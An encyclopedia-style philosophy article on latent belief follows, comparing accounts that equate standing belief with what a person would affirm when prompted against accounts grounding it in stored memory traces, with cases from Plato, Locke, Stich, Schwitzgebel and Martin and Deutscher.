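# Latent belief: stored memory, possible answers and what an agent believes

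## Beliefs that are held but not in mind

People believe far more than they are thinking about at any moment. Someone who is cooking still believes that Paris is in France and that her sister is older than she is. Philosophers call a belief occurrent when it is in mind or being used in thought or action, and standing when the person holds it but it is not occurrent. Many call standing beliefs "dispositional beliefs". A latent belief is a standing belief that ordinary questioning may fail to bring out. Latent beliefs are awkward for any theory of belief because we usually learn what people believe by asking them. One family of accounts identifies a latent belief with the answers a person would give if asked in the right way. Another identifies it with something stored in the person's memory.

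### A surname that will not come

Marta is telling a friend about the man who lived next door to her ten years ago. His surname was Halloran. She can picture his car and his dog, but when the friend asks for his name, she can't recall it. The friend half remembers that it began with an H, and Marta immediately says "Halloran". She would also have picked the name out of a list of eight surnames.

Marta learned years ago that her neighbour's surname was Halloran, but a minute before she was given a single letter as a hint, she could not have told anyone the name. Whether she believed then that it was Halloran is unclear. One letter is too little to teach her the name afresh, which suggests that she did, but her inability to say it counts against this.

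Once Marta has said the name, her belief is occurrent. If she already had it, she had it as a standing belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the thought rarely crosses his mind. The entry compares standing beliefs with properties such as solubility. Salt is soluble even while it sits dry in the jar, but only because it would dissolve under some conditions. For Marta, the letter H provides such a condition. Standing beliefs also differ in how easily they come to mind, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, and different prompts activate them differently.

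A standing belief is more than a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form a belief one does not yet have. For example, Marta has no opinion on whether it is raining behind her. She would form one if she turned round, but nobody would say she already has it.

Psychologists describe the same episode in terms of storage and retrieval. A memory trace, or engram, is the lasting change that an experience leaves in a system and that helps cause later remembering. A cue is whatever starts or guides retrieval, such as the friend's question, the letter H, the list, or the sight of the old house. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished two explanations for a failure to recall. The trace may be gone, so that the information is no longer available, or it may be intact but the person cannot find it under the present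 conditions, so that the information is available but not accessible.

Koriat (2000), in *Control Processes in Remembering*, applies this distinction to cases like Marta's, where someone can't recall an acquaintance's name now but recalls it later. He cites a study by Williams and Hollan in which subspects spent an hour a day trying to recall the names of people in their high school graduating class, 4 to 19 years after graduation. They were still producing new names after as much as ten hours, spread over two weeks. Koriat infers that those names must have been available in the first hour. This inference is good if the late names were correct and nobody had supplied them in the meantime.

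Marta's own conviction is a poorer guide to what she has stored. Koriat (1995) observes that people who cannot find a name are sometimes sure that they know it and would recall it given enough time. Koriat (1993) argued from three experiments that this feeling of knowing arises from whatever the attempt at retrieval turns up, right or wrong, rather than from looking into the store and seeing the name there. In his model, a mistaken syllable can strengthen the feeling just as a correct one can.

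Even if Marta had passed over "Halloran" in the list, the trace might still have been there. Recognition tests usually detect more memories than recall tests do, but they can miss some too. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had sixteen people learn 48 pairs of words until they had gone through the list twice without a mistake, and then tested whether they recognised the second word of each pair. They failed to recognise about 10 per cent of those words.

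### What she would say if asked

The idea that belief is a matter of what a person would affirm can be put as a schema, and the name "elicitation account" will serve for any view that fits it:

*S believes p if S would affirm p under prompts of type C.*

Here S is a person or other agent and p is a proposition. For the schema to be an account of what belief is, its "if" must mean "if and only if", so that someone who would not affirm p does not believe it. Type C must exclude misleading prompts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions for assent: the person understands the language, wishes to reveal her true opinion and is physically able to answer. It seems right to add that the prompt must not give the answer away. If the friend had announced that the man's name was Halloran, Marta's agreement would have been no evidence of what she believed before.

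Even with C fixed, the schema doesn't specify how many of the prompts must bring S to affirm p. The existential reading requires only one, the universal reading requires every normal prompt, and the majority reading requires most of them. The degree reading has no cut-off and instead treats the degree of belief as equal to the share of prompts that succeed.

Suppose that at noon on Monday Marta's friend could use any of ten fair prompts to ask her whether the neighbour's surname was Halloran. The prompts differ in wording, in what the conversation has just touched on, and in whether a photograph of the house is on the table. The friend will use only one of them, so no answer can affect another. Marta would answer "yes" to seven of the prompts and "no" to the other three, perhaps because those three remind her of the similar name Hanrahan. Let p be the proposition that the surname was Halloran,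 n the number of fair prompts, and k the number at which Marta would affirm p.

| Reading | Condition for believing p | Result when k = 7 and n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | k is at least 1 | Marta believes p |
| Universal | k = n | Marta does not believe p |
| Majority | k is more than n/2 | Marta believes p |
| Degree | none; the degree is k/n | Marta believes p to degree 0.7 |

The four results are based on the same ten facts about Marta. Two people can agree about everything she would say and still disagree about whether she believes p, if one accepts the universal reading and the other accepts the existential one.

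On the degree reading, the 0.7 in the last row measures how widely an answer holds across prompts. It is easily confused with a person's confidence, which philosophers and economists also call "degree of belief" and commonly measure by bets. Someone whose confidence in p is 0.7 should pay at most 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if p is true and nothing otherwise. Confidence may vary independently of how widely an answer holds. A person whose confidence stays at 0.7 might well say "yes" to all ten questions, while Marta might be quite certain each time she answers, but certain of different things at different prompts.

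A further difficulty with counting prompts is that adding reworded questions can change the result. If we add five more fair questions, each a slight rewording of one of the three that fail, and all five fail too, Marta affirms p at 7 prompts out of 15, or about 0.47. On the majority reading she no longer believes p, although nothing in her has changed. The existential and universal readings have the advantage that their results stay the same, but under them a single odd prompt can decide the matter.

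Philosophers met the same problem in the general theory of dispositions. A fragile object is, roughly, one that would break if dropped, but it is hard to say how many of the possible drops must break it. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, describe a sturdy concrete block that would shatter only if it landed on one corner at exactly the right angle and with the right force. The block is not fragile, so breaking in one case is not enough. A crystal glass that would survive just one peculiar kind of fall is still fragile, so an object can be fragile without breaking in every case. They propose that a thing has a disposition when it would show the effect in "some suitable proportion" of the relevant cases.

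Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, asks what "suitable" means. A typical fragile thing might break in at least 70 per cent of the cases in which someone drops it, while a man disposed to become violent in the evening might do so on a third of evenings. If the relevant cases are all situations, including the many in which a glass stands safely in a cupboard, the glass may break in fewer than 1 per cent of them and still count as fragile. The proportion can thus lie almost anywhere between "at least one" and "all", and Vetter objects that such a flexible quantity tells us very little. Similarly, calling Marta's belief a disposition to affirm p does not select one of the four readings, so a defender of the elicitation account needs another reason for choosing among them.

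One response is to stop asking for a single verdict on whether someone believes something. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) imagine Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. Asked who lives in 23-H, Jack cannot say. Asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. Jack should be able to answer both questions if he simply believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, and neither if he simply does not. Elga and Rayo therefore describe him with an "access table", which lists the information he can use in each choice situation. Their proposal is part of a wider view called fragmentation, which holds that a mind's information is divided into parts that different tasks or cues call up.

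Using an access table does not entirely avoid the counting problem, because someone must still decide when two questions are different enough to need separate rows. Elga and Rayo ask for rows fine enough to capture as much as possible of what the person would rationally do, but coarse enough that the table remains a systematic description instead of a bare list. This advice is sensible but leaves room for judgement, so two careful people could draw up different tables for Jack.

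### What her memory has kept

On the trace account, a standing belief is, or requires, a memory trace that carries its content. Someone can fail to recall a belief and still hold it, because the trace can remain when a cue fails to retrieve it.

Each account resembles a broader view in the philosophy of belief. Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* defines dispositionalism as the view that a person believes something when she has the relevant pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who are critics of the view, stress that it takes believing to be nothing more than having such dispositions. The elicitation account is a narrow version, limited to the disposition to affirm. A broader dispositionalist would also ask whether Marta would be surprised to find "Hanrahan" on an old letter to her neighbour, and whether she would look under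 H in an address book.

Representationalism is the view that a person believes something when an inner representation with that content plays the right causal role in her thinking. The trace account applies this idea to beliefs that are out of mind, but many representationalists also require the stored item to be ready for use in reasoning and planning. A trace too inaccessible to be used might fail that test. For some theorists, then, the trace is the belief, and for others it is only one ingredient, which is why the definition above has "is, or requires".

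The accounts give the same result for most of what people believe. Marta knows her own surname, has a memory trace of it, and would give it in response to almost any fair prompt. The accounts give different results in two kinds of case.

In one case, a trace exists but nothing retrieves it. Suppose the trace of "Halloran" survived, but neither the letter, the list nor a walk down the old street would ever have brought the name back. Then Marta does not believe p on any of the four readings, and on the degree reading her degree of belief is zero. If a trace is sufficient for belief, she does believe it. Such a trace might still be detectable, because traces can have effects other than recall. A person who learned a list of word pairs two weeks ago may be unable to recall most of them and yet find the forgotten pairs easier to learn a second time. Something has lasted, though whether it counts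 as a belief is a further question.

The opposite case is an answer that a person can give without having stored it. People asked whether the number of planets is less than 11 will say yes without hesitation, though few can have stored that proposition. Philosophers call this a tacit belief, one whose content follows quickly from what the person has stored. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with buying books, in which a customer who wants fast delivery need not care whether the shop had the book in its warehouse or printed it on demand. The comparison suits the planets example well enough, since the answer follows from something people have already stored. It is more troubling when a question prompts someone to make up her mind. Asked whether Halloran would have liked the new tram line, Marta may answer "yes" at once, having never considered it. Unless type C excludes questions of this kind,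 the elicitation account implies that she already had a belief that she formed only in answering.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Imagined cases like Marta's and Jack's can test whether an account fits our considered judgements about who believes what, but they cannot show how often real memories behave that way. Experiments on cues can help show this. They treat everyone alike until recall, then give some people more help than others. Tulving and Pearlstone insisted on this order because a difference in recall can then reflect a difference in access alone, provided that lucky guesses do not explain it. The trace account depends heavily on such results. Other experiments change the wording of a question and look for changes in what people later remember. They test an assumption that is convenient for both accounts, that asking about a state of mind reveals it without changing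 it.

Surveys that ask the same person a question more than once come closest to measuring k and n in real life, but they cannot detect traces, and an earlier answer or something that happened in between may affect a later answer. Researchers can avoid these effects when studying language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, by giving each prompt to the same unchanged model in a new conversation. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model never encoded from facts that it encoded but fails to recall. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether the beliefs that researchers attribute to a model predict its later behaviour. Successful prediction would support treating a model as a believer for practical purposes, but the paper acknowledges that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything.

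## Belief as what a person would affirm if asked

### The slave boy and the square

Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, contains an early argument that questions can bring out opinions a person already has. Meno doubts that anyone can search for something he does not yet know, since he would not recognise it if he found it. Socrates replies that what we call learning is recollection. To show this, he questions one of Meno's slaves, a boy who speaks Greek but has never studied geometry.

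Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides, which has an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy says they would be twice as long. Socrates leads him to see that four-foot sides give an area of sixteen square feet. The boy tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he does not know. Socrates takes the square with four-foot sides, which consists of four copies of the original, and draws a diagonal across each copy so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Half of each copy, or two square feet, lies inside the tilted square, so its area is eight square feet. The boy agrees at each step and finally affirms that a square built on the original's diagonal has twice its area.

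Socrates insists that he has taught the boy nothing and that the boy has answered with his own opinions. He concludes that these true opinions were already in the boy. In this simple version of the elicitation account, the boy already had the opinion because he would affirm the theorem under questioning. Socrates then adds that the boy's soul must have learned geometry before he was born, since nobody has taught him geometry in this life. This is closer to a trace account, because it explains the answers by something the soul learned and kept.

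If affirming something under questioning shows that the opinion was there all along, then the boy had also believed all along that doubling the sides would double the area, because he readily affirmed that too. He would have held this false opinion alongside the theorem that contradicts it. Socrates also drew the diagonals himself and put most of the steps as leading questions. A more modest description is that the boy could count squares and see when a line cuts one in half, and that he used these abilities to form an opinion he had not held before.

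### Assent on first hearing

John Locke made the general objection in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), where he attacked the doctrine that some principles are innate, such as the principle that a thing cannot both be and not be. Defenders of the doctrine pointed out that people assent to these principles as soon as they hear and understand them. Locke replied that people assent just as promptly to "one and two are equal to three", "white is not black" and countless similar statements. If being ready to assent to a truth is enough to have it in mind, then a person already has in mind every truth she could ever come to accept, and calling some truths innate no longer distinguishes them from the rest. He also asked why anyone would need to propose these principles to people who already had them.

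Locke allowed that people can know things they are not thinking about. In his view, an idea can be in the memory if the mind once perceived it and can bring it back. So he could accept that Marta in some sense had her neighbour's surname in her mind, while denying the same of the slave boy and the theorem.

Leibniz answered Locke in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written in the first years of the eighteenth century but not published until 1765. He argued that there is something between having a thought and merely being able to have it. A sculptor can carve a Hercules out of any block of marble. But if the veins in one block already mark out the shape of Hercules, the figure is in a way in that block, even though the sculptor must work to uncover it. Leibniz thought the truths of arithmetic and geometry are in the mind like this, and he cited the boy in the *Meno* as an illustration.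 He didn't say the same of "sweet is not bitter", because our ideas of sweet and bitter come from the senses.

Leibniz can use the veined marble to answer the objection that everything would count as innate, since most blocks have no such veins. The comparison gives less support to the elicitation account, because a mind with a natural tendency towards a theorem may still need to form the belief, as the sculptor needs to carve the figure. Leibniz was defending innate truths, so showing that the boy already believed the theorem requires a further argument.

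### Retrieving an answer and working one out

In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), Robert Audi used memory to distinguish a standing belief from a disposition to believe. A person can retrieve a standing belief from memory, but if she has only a disposition to believe, she must still form the belief, for example by looking or reasoning. She will say "yes" when asked in either case, perhaps equally fast, so what she would affirm does not show which of the two she has.

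Suppose Nadia learned at school, when she was nine, that a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Asked whether 112 is divisible by 3, which she has never considered before, she adds 1, 1 and 2, gets 4, and says "no" within a second or two. It seems natural to say that she has just worked out the answer, and odd to say that she has believed it since she was nine.

On the elicitation account, however, Nadia has believed it for years. She would affirm it under every fair prompt, so she counts as believing it on the existential, universal and majority readings, and she scores the maximum of 1 on the degree reading. Marta, who used her neighbour's surname for years and would now affirm it at seven prompts out of ten, scores 0.7. The account therefore implies that Nadia's belief in a proposition she has never considered is firmer than Marta's belief about a name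 she once knew well.

One way out is to accept the result and call Nadia's belief tacit, like the belief that the number of planets is less than 11. But swiftness is a matter of degree, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, there is no sharp line between what someone tacitly believes and what she could merely work out. Nadia needs a second for 112, several seconds for 4,718,235, whose digits add up to 30, and several minutes for a number with three hundred digits. She uses the same method each time. If she already believes the answer about 112, it is hard to say how long a number must be before she no longer believes the answer in advance. If she does not, it is less clear that people already believe the number of planets is less than 11, since comparing 8 with 11 also takes a step, even if it is too easy to notice.

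### When asking creates the belief

Nadia's case is a problem because the question starts the process that produces the belief. Hacker observes in *Of the Ontology of Belief* that this is common. Someone who is unsure whether she believes p usually considers the evidence for p, rather than evidence about herself, and comes to a conclusion about it. In Hacker's view, she is making up her mind rather than finding out what she had believed all along. Her answer may be honest and still show only what she believes from now on.

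The same problem arises with dispositions that have nothing to do with minds. In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever something touches it. Current would flow if someone touched the wire, even though it is not live now. Similarly, asking a person whether p is true can cause her to form the belief that p, so she may not yet believe p even if she would affirm it when asked.

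Defenders of the elicitation account can reply by restricting type C, the class of prompts that count. They can require that the question supply no new evidence, that the person reach her answer without new inference, and that she answer sincerely. Each restriction removes some bad cases but has a drawback.

The ban on new evidence rules out a friend telling Marta the surname. But it needs careful wording, because the letter H is also information, though too little to teach her the name. The ban has to allow prompts that help someone reach an answer while excluding those that give her enough to reach it without any earlier knowledge.

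The ban on new inference excludes Nadia's answer and the slave boy's. Taken strictly, it also excludes the answer about the planets, and with it much of what people ordinarily count as belief. A more serious problem is that nobody can apply the ban by looking at answers alone. Suppose a classmate of Nadia's once memorised a list of numbers that are not divisible by 3, and 112 was on it. He and Nadia would answer every question about 112 in the same way. If he has a standing belief about 112 and she does not, the difference lies in how they reach the answer, particularly in whether memory supplies it ready-made, which is what the trace account is about. A defender must therefore either adopt the ban, which makes belief depend partly on storage, or accept that Nadia believed the answer all along.

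If the schema is meant to define belief, requiring sincerity threatens to make it circular, since to affirm something sincerely is, roughly, to affirm it because one believes it. A defender could instead require that the person wants to be informative. That condition mentions a desire, which is a problem only for those who hope to define belief without mentioning any other state of mind.

### Mrs T

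The restrictions do not deal with someone who gives an answer from memory, sincerely and without inference, but no longer understands it. Stephen Stich described such a person in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). Mrs T was a young woman when an assassin killed President William McKinley in 1901, and the event greatly impressed her. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Near the end of her life, when Stich asked what had happened to McKinley, she still replied that he was assassinated. But she could not say whether McKinley was alive or dead, and she no longer knew what an assassination was or whether people who are assassinated die. When Stich asked about McKinley again, she repeated that he was assassinated.

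Stich concludes that she no longer believes it, and it is hard to disagree. She still reliably affirms the sentence, so affirmation is not enough for belief. Her case is also awkward for a crude account of belief as a stored memory trace, because her memory has evidently kept the words.

A defender of the elicitation account can point out that the usual conditions for assent include understanding the language, and that Mrs T doesn't understand "assassinated". This is fair, but we discover this only by asking her other questions, such as whether McKinley is dead. Her answer to the original question is evidence of belief only if she would also give suitable answers to many related ones.

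How many related answers she needs is unclear. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) describes a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Before a quiz on dates, we might say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620, but we might not say so if we wanted to know what she understands about the settlement of America. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder example in which Ani thinks that whales are fish, yet few would deny that she shares the ordinary belief that salmon are fish. At some point between Ani's case and Mrs T's, a person knows too little about related matters to have the belief.

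### Believing without affirming

Affirmation also seems unnecessary for belief. Someone in Moscow in 1937 who thought that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason never to say so. The obvious reply is that he would say so if he had nothing to fear and wished to be open. Stich gave a fuller reply in a 1978 article, quoted in Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. A normal, cooperative person who believes p will generally say so when asked. If paralysis or a wish to mislead prevents her, the question will still generally produce a characteristic experience, which Stich describes as being aware that p. This amounts to a silent affirmation, and it deals well with secrets. But it goes beyond the plain schema, since it counts something that happens only in the person's mind.

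Animals and infants are a harder case because they cannot affirm anything, aloud or silently. A dog that hears someone pick up its lead and runs to the door seems to believe that it is going for a walk. Some philosophers deny this or come close to denying it. Bernard Williams held that assertion is the most straightforward expression of belief and that we ascribe beliefs to animals only in an impoverished and somewhat conventional sense. Hacker, however, thinks it plain that small children and the higher animals have beliefs. If he is right, affirmation is at most a sign of belief in creatures that can speak.

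Even people who can speak have beliefs they cannot put into words. Marley-Payne's example is Maya, who finds her way around Brussels using a mental image of its streets but could not describe most of what the image contains. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) adds beliefs about what coffee smells like and what a friend's face looks like. Maya could no doubt say "yes, that's the way" if someone pointed down the right street, so a broader version of type C might include gestures, photographs and places as prompts, but the dog could not give even that kind of answer.

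People's conduct can also contradict what they say. In Tamar Gendler's example, a visitor to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon sincerely says that the glass will hold her, but trembles, sweats and wants to get off. In Schwitzgebel's, Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed and tells people so, but the next morning he sets off towards it as usual. On the elicitation account, the visitor believes she is safe and Ben believes the bridge is closed. Marley-Payne uses "intellectualism" for the general view that such people believe only what they say or consciously judge.

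The best argument for intellectualism is that only what we say and judge responds to evidence in the way belief should. Gendler points out that the visitor would change her opinion at once if she learned that the glass was weak, whereas no assurance from the staff stops her trembling. Marley-Payne replies that speech is not so responsive either. He imagines a man who defends eating meat and is unmoved by any description of the meat industry, but who would change his mind if he visited a slaughterhouse. Trembling may also respond to the right kind of evidence, since the visitor might calm down after jumping on the glass a few times. Likewise, Ben turns back when he sees the diversion signs. Considered answers are also not always the best informed. Marley-Payne cites a 1999 experiment by Halberstadt and Levine in which basketball experts who had to analyse their reasons before predicting a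 result did worse than experts who simply predicted it.

These examples count against the claim that only speech shows intelligence. They are weaker evidence that the trembling visitor believes she is in danger. Marley-Payne sets up the case so that her trembling would respond to evidence, but a fear that fades with experience may still be only a fear. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, favours treating conflicts of this kind as in-between belief, where it is not quite right either to say that the person believes the thing or to deny it.

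### From speech to a whole pattern

One response to all these cases is to keep treating belief as a matter of dispositions but stop giving affirmation a special place. Gilbert Ryle took this line in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). On his account, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin readily tells herself and others that it is thin, agrees when they say so, objects when they deny it and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other skaters. Ryle distinguished dispositions that show themselves in one way from those, like belief, that show themselves in many. Philosophers call the second kind "multi-track". Hacker's example is hardness, since a hard object resists deformation, makes a sound when struck and scratches softer surfaces.

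Schwitzgebel has developed the most detailed account of this kind. It rests on what he calls a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that we tend to associate with a belief. In his example, the belief that there is beer in the fridge, some of the dispositions concern behaviour, such as saying that there is beer, looking in the fridge when one wants a beer, and offering one to a thirsty guest. Others concern conscious experience, such as feeling surprised if the fridge is empty, or thinking, such as being ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. On this account, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is just to match the stereotype closely enough and in the right respects. The more of the dispositions someone has, and the more central they are, the more appropriate it is to say that she believes it.

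No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. Affirming p is usually among the most central, which is why asking people is a good way to find out what they believe. But people can assent to sentences they don't really understand, as Mrs T did, and they can deceive themselves. The dog has no disposition to speak, but it has several others that belong to the stereotype for expecting a walk.

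People can also conceal what they believe. Suppose Joe knows there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to admit it. Schwitzgebel argues that Joe lacks nothing that matters to the belief, because dispositions take effect only when other things are equal, and Joe's stinginess excuses his silence. He is silent only around thirsty guests. When he is alone he will go to the fridge, and he may be saying to himself all the while that the beer is in there. If Joe denied having any beer with no motive to lie and no misunderstanding, we should expect him to depart from the stereotype in many other ways too, and we should conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there. Schwitzgebel gives no rule for telling an excuse from a real departure, but he points out that respectable generalisations in other areas lack such a rule too. One example is that traffic in Los Angeles slows at about five o'clock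 on weekdays, which allows for exceptions such as holidays and freak snowstorms.

In 1963 Hilary Putnam raised an extreme case of concealment against dispositional accounts of pain: "super-spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves to show almost nothing of it. Schwitzgebel's *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017) responds with a planet whose inhabitants have machines that keep soluble things from dissolving. A membrane closes round a sugar cube as soon as it enters the water, or beams of radiation knock the escaping molecules back into place. The sugar never dissolves, but it is still soluble, and nobody would conclude that solubility has nothing to do with dissolving. Similarly, a community in which nobody ever expressed an opinion could still be full of believers. They would also still feel surprise and silently draw conclusions, the inner part of the pattern that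 older behaviourist accounts left out.

The account applies directly to forgotten names, because Schwitzgebel discusses his own. He would recognise the surnames of many people he knew at college and agree if someone mentioned them, but he could not produce them if asked an open question. He was also forgetting the telephone number of his last flat in Berkeley. At first he could recite it easily, then only with effort, and by the time of writing only with a prompt. He expected that he would later be able to pick it out of a list, and that in ten years it might be gone. His confidence varied with the prompt instead of falling steadily, so one prompt could leave him certain of the number and another with no idea.

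Schwitzgebel would therefore describe what Marta can do with which prompts, and say that once this description is complete, there is no further question about whether she *really* believes that the name was Halloran. This avoids choosing among the four readings of the elicitation schema. The drawback is that how close a match someone needs, and in which respects, depends on the purposes of whoever is describing her. Vetter's complaint that "some suitable proportion" is so flexible that it tells us very little applies here too. Schwitzgebel regards the flexibility as an advantage, since we describe people's characters in the same loose way and find it useful.

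### Whether the pattern is the belief

Hacker gives ten reasons for denying that belief is a disposition of any kind. Several rely on how we speak about human dispositions, such as irritability and tactlessness, which are lasting traits of character that show themselves regularly. A person can believe something for half a minute and never act on it, and believing that it will rain this afternoon is not part of anyone's character. These points are accurate about the ordinary word "disposition", but they don't count against Schwitzgebel's view, because he uses the word for anything of the form "in condition C, this object is likely to enter state S". He also says that he is offering a clearer replacement for our ordinary notion of belief, which he thinks is a little confused.

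Hacker has a stronger argument that believing something can't be the same as tending to act as if it were true. "I believe that Stalin was benevolent, but he wasn't" is a kind of contradiction, but "I tend to act as if Stalin were benevolent, but he wasn't" is not, and under Stalin it could have been a sensible person's private thought. This argument works against accounts that consider only outward behaviour. It has much less force against Schwitzgebel's, because someone who privately thinks that Stalin was a tyrant lacks most of the inner part of the pattern for believing that he was benevolent.

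Hacker's most troublesome objection is about explanation. Suppose a man sets off to meet the 12.53 train because he believes that his friend is on it. His belief gives his reason for acting, and he is disposed to go to the station as a result of it. An account that identifies the belief with such dispositions seems only to restate that he was disposed to go, without explaining why. A dispositionalist can answer that the belief is the whole pattern of dispositions, so citing it connects the trip to the station with much else that the man would do, think and feel. Similarly, when we learn that a glass broke because it was fragile, we learn that no extraordinary blow was needed. A physicist could still explain more by describing the structure that makes the glass fragile.

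Moore and Botterill raise a different objection, which they call the argument from interactive function. What a person does depends on how a belief combines with her other beliefs, desires and fears, so a belief by itself does not incline her to do anything in particular. Socrates, for example, drank from the cup even though he believed it contained hemlock. They think the example of the beer in the fridge is misleading because most people share the relevant desires. People who believe that it is 6.30 in the morning may go back to sleep, run for a train or wake the children, and no list of such responses would be complete. Beliefs such as that Napoleon died on St Helena lead to almost no typical behaviour.

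They concede that one disposition remains in this last class of cases: a person who believes the proposition and wants to be informative will affirm it when asked. This is the elicitation account, which they call the "quiz-game version" of dispositionalism. They find it "lamentably thin" and note that it cannot apply to animals or to beliefs that do not take the form of sentences.

Schwitzgebel replied to an earlier version of the objection, which goes back to Roderick Chisholm in the 1950s, by granting that nobody can specify what a believer will do without mentioning her other beliefs and desires. That would defeat an attempt to define all talk of the mind in terms of behaviour, but he makes no such attempt. Moore and Botterill think this reply misses the point. They compare his approach to defining the distance between two places by the travel times between them using various means of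 transport, with limping treated as an exception. Since the distance stays the same while the times vary endlessly, it is better to start with the distance. They argue that we should likewise start with the information a belief contains and treat the varying responses as its effects.

The pattern of responses that goes with believing Napoleon died on St Helena is probably richer than Moore and Botterill allow. Someone with this belief would be surprised to see a plaque marking Napoleon's deathbed in Paris, would conclude that he died on an island, and would notice the mistake in a novel that had him die in battle. These responses depend on the person's other beliefs, but hardly at all on what they want. The comparison with distance is harder to answer, because even someone who accepts the whole pattern must still explain what unifies it. Moore and Botterill also object to Schwitzgebel's explanation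 of stereotypes, in which he says that a white or three-legged tiger is still a tiger, though not a typical one. They reply that it is still a tiger because of an underlying nature that normally produces stripes and four legs, however well it matches the stereotype.

Schwitzgebel prefers to model belief on personality traits, where nobody expects a hidden nature behind the pattern. To be hot-tempered is just to be quick to anger, slow to cool off and so on. He also declines to claim that his account captures what belief really is, and he allows that accounts based on inner representations will sometimes be more useful. Marta's surname may be such a case. A complete list of the prompts that work and those that fail would not explain why a single letter was enough to bring back the other seven. Something in her must explain it, but a dispositionalist can accept that and still deny that this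 something is her belief.

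## Belief as a trace stored in memory

On the trace account, one letter was enough to bring back "Halloran" because living next door to the man had left a lasting change in Marta. That change has to connect those years with the present conversation, across a long period in which she never thought of the name. It also has to explain why she says "Halloran" and not "Henderson", which begins with the same letter.

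### Martin and Deutscher's conditions

C. B. Martin, who devised the example of the dead wire, wrote the best-known defence of traces with Max Deutscher. Their article *Remembering* (1966) deals with memory, mainly of past events, and only indirectly with belief. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, describe how it came to dominate the philosophy of memory over the following decades. It begins with three conditions, which Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote in full. For a public event e, a person S remembers e only if:

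1. S now represents e, within certain limits of accuracy.
2. S observed e.
3. S's experience of e produced a state in S, or a series of states, that in turn helped to produce the present representation.

"Represents" is a broad term here that covers describing, picturing or painting an event. Remembering an event clearly requires having observed it. Langland-Hassan remarks in *Propping up the Causal Theory* that he cannot remember the Battle of Waterloo because he was not there. But having been there is not enough. A patient who accurately pictures her own heart surgery does not remember it if she relies entirely on what the surgeon told her.

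The causal condition rules out lucky guesses. Michaelian and Robins imagine Roger, who goes to a magic show, later loses all his memories in an accident, and starts inventing stories about his past. One story happens to match the show in every detail, but Roger is only imagining, because the show had no part in producing the story.

Martin and Deutscher describe a painter who is asked for an imaginary scene and paints a detailed farmyard that he thinks he is making up. His parents recognise it as a place he saw once as a child. Martin and Deutscher hold that he is remembering the farmyard, although he doesn't think he is. This is plausible, since it would be an extraordinary coincidence if seeing the farmyard as a child had nothing to do with the picture.

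The painter's trace of the farmyard is at work without his knowledge, but he has no latent belief that the farmyard exists or that he ever saw it, and he would say so if asked. Some philosophers deny that he even remembers it. Michaelian and Robins report that Dorothea Debus, for example, argues that a memory is genuine only if the person is disposed to take it into account when judging what happened in the past. Whether or not the painter remembers the farmyard, his case shows that a trace with the right content is not sufficient for belief.

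Martin and Deutscher then tightened the causal condition. In one of their cases, Kent has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. A second accident destroys Kent's memory of the first. Gray tells him about the first accident, and Kent can again describe it accurately. His original experience helped cause this new account, because without it he would have had nothing to tell Gray. But it did so only through what Gray told him, so Kent has merely learned about the accident again. Martin and Deutscher therefore require that a state left in the person by the original experience help produce the account when the person is prompted.

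They reject the simpler rule that the whole causal chain must stay inside the person's body, using the example of a student who cannot remember some chemical formulae. He writes them on his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch in the examination. The chain never leaves his body, yet he does not remember what he read in the chemistry book. He gets everything he writes down from his palm, whereas Marta gets only one letter from her friend and produces seven more, so she must have another source.

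### Why the trace must have structure

Someone can still meet the requirement about prompting merely because his experience has left him willing to accept anything. Suppose a hypnotist at the magic show puts Roger into a highly suggestible state that can be revived later. His friend Lane revives it and describes the show accurately, and Roger accepts every word. Roger was at the show, his account of it is correct, and a state that the show produced in him is active while Lane is talking. Still, he does not remember the show, and he would have accepted Lane's description even if Lane had added an elephant.

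Roger's suggestibility helps to explain why he gives an account of the show but contributes nothing to its content. Martin and Deutscher concluded that a memory trace must be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered, as the groove in a gramophone record is of the music. A trace of the show would have to vary with what Roger saw, as the groove varies with the music, but he would have been just as suggestible after a different show.

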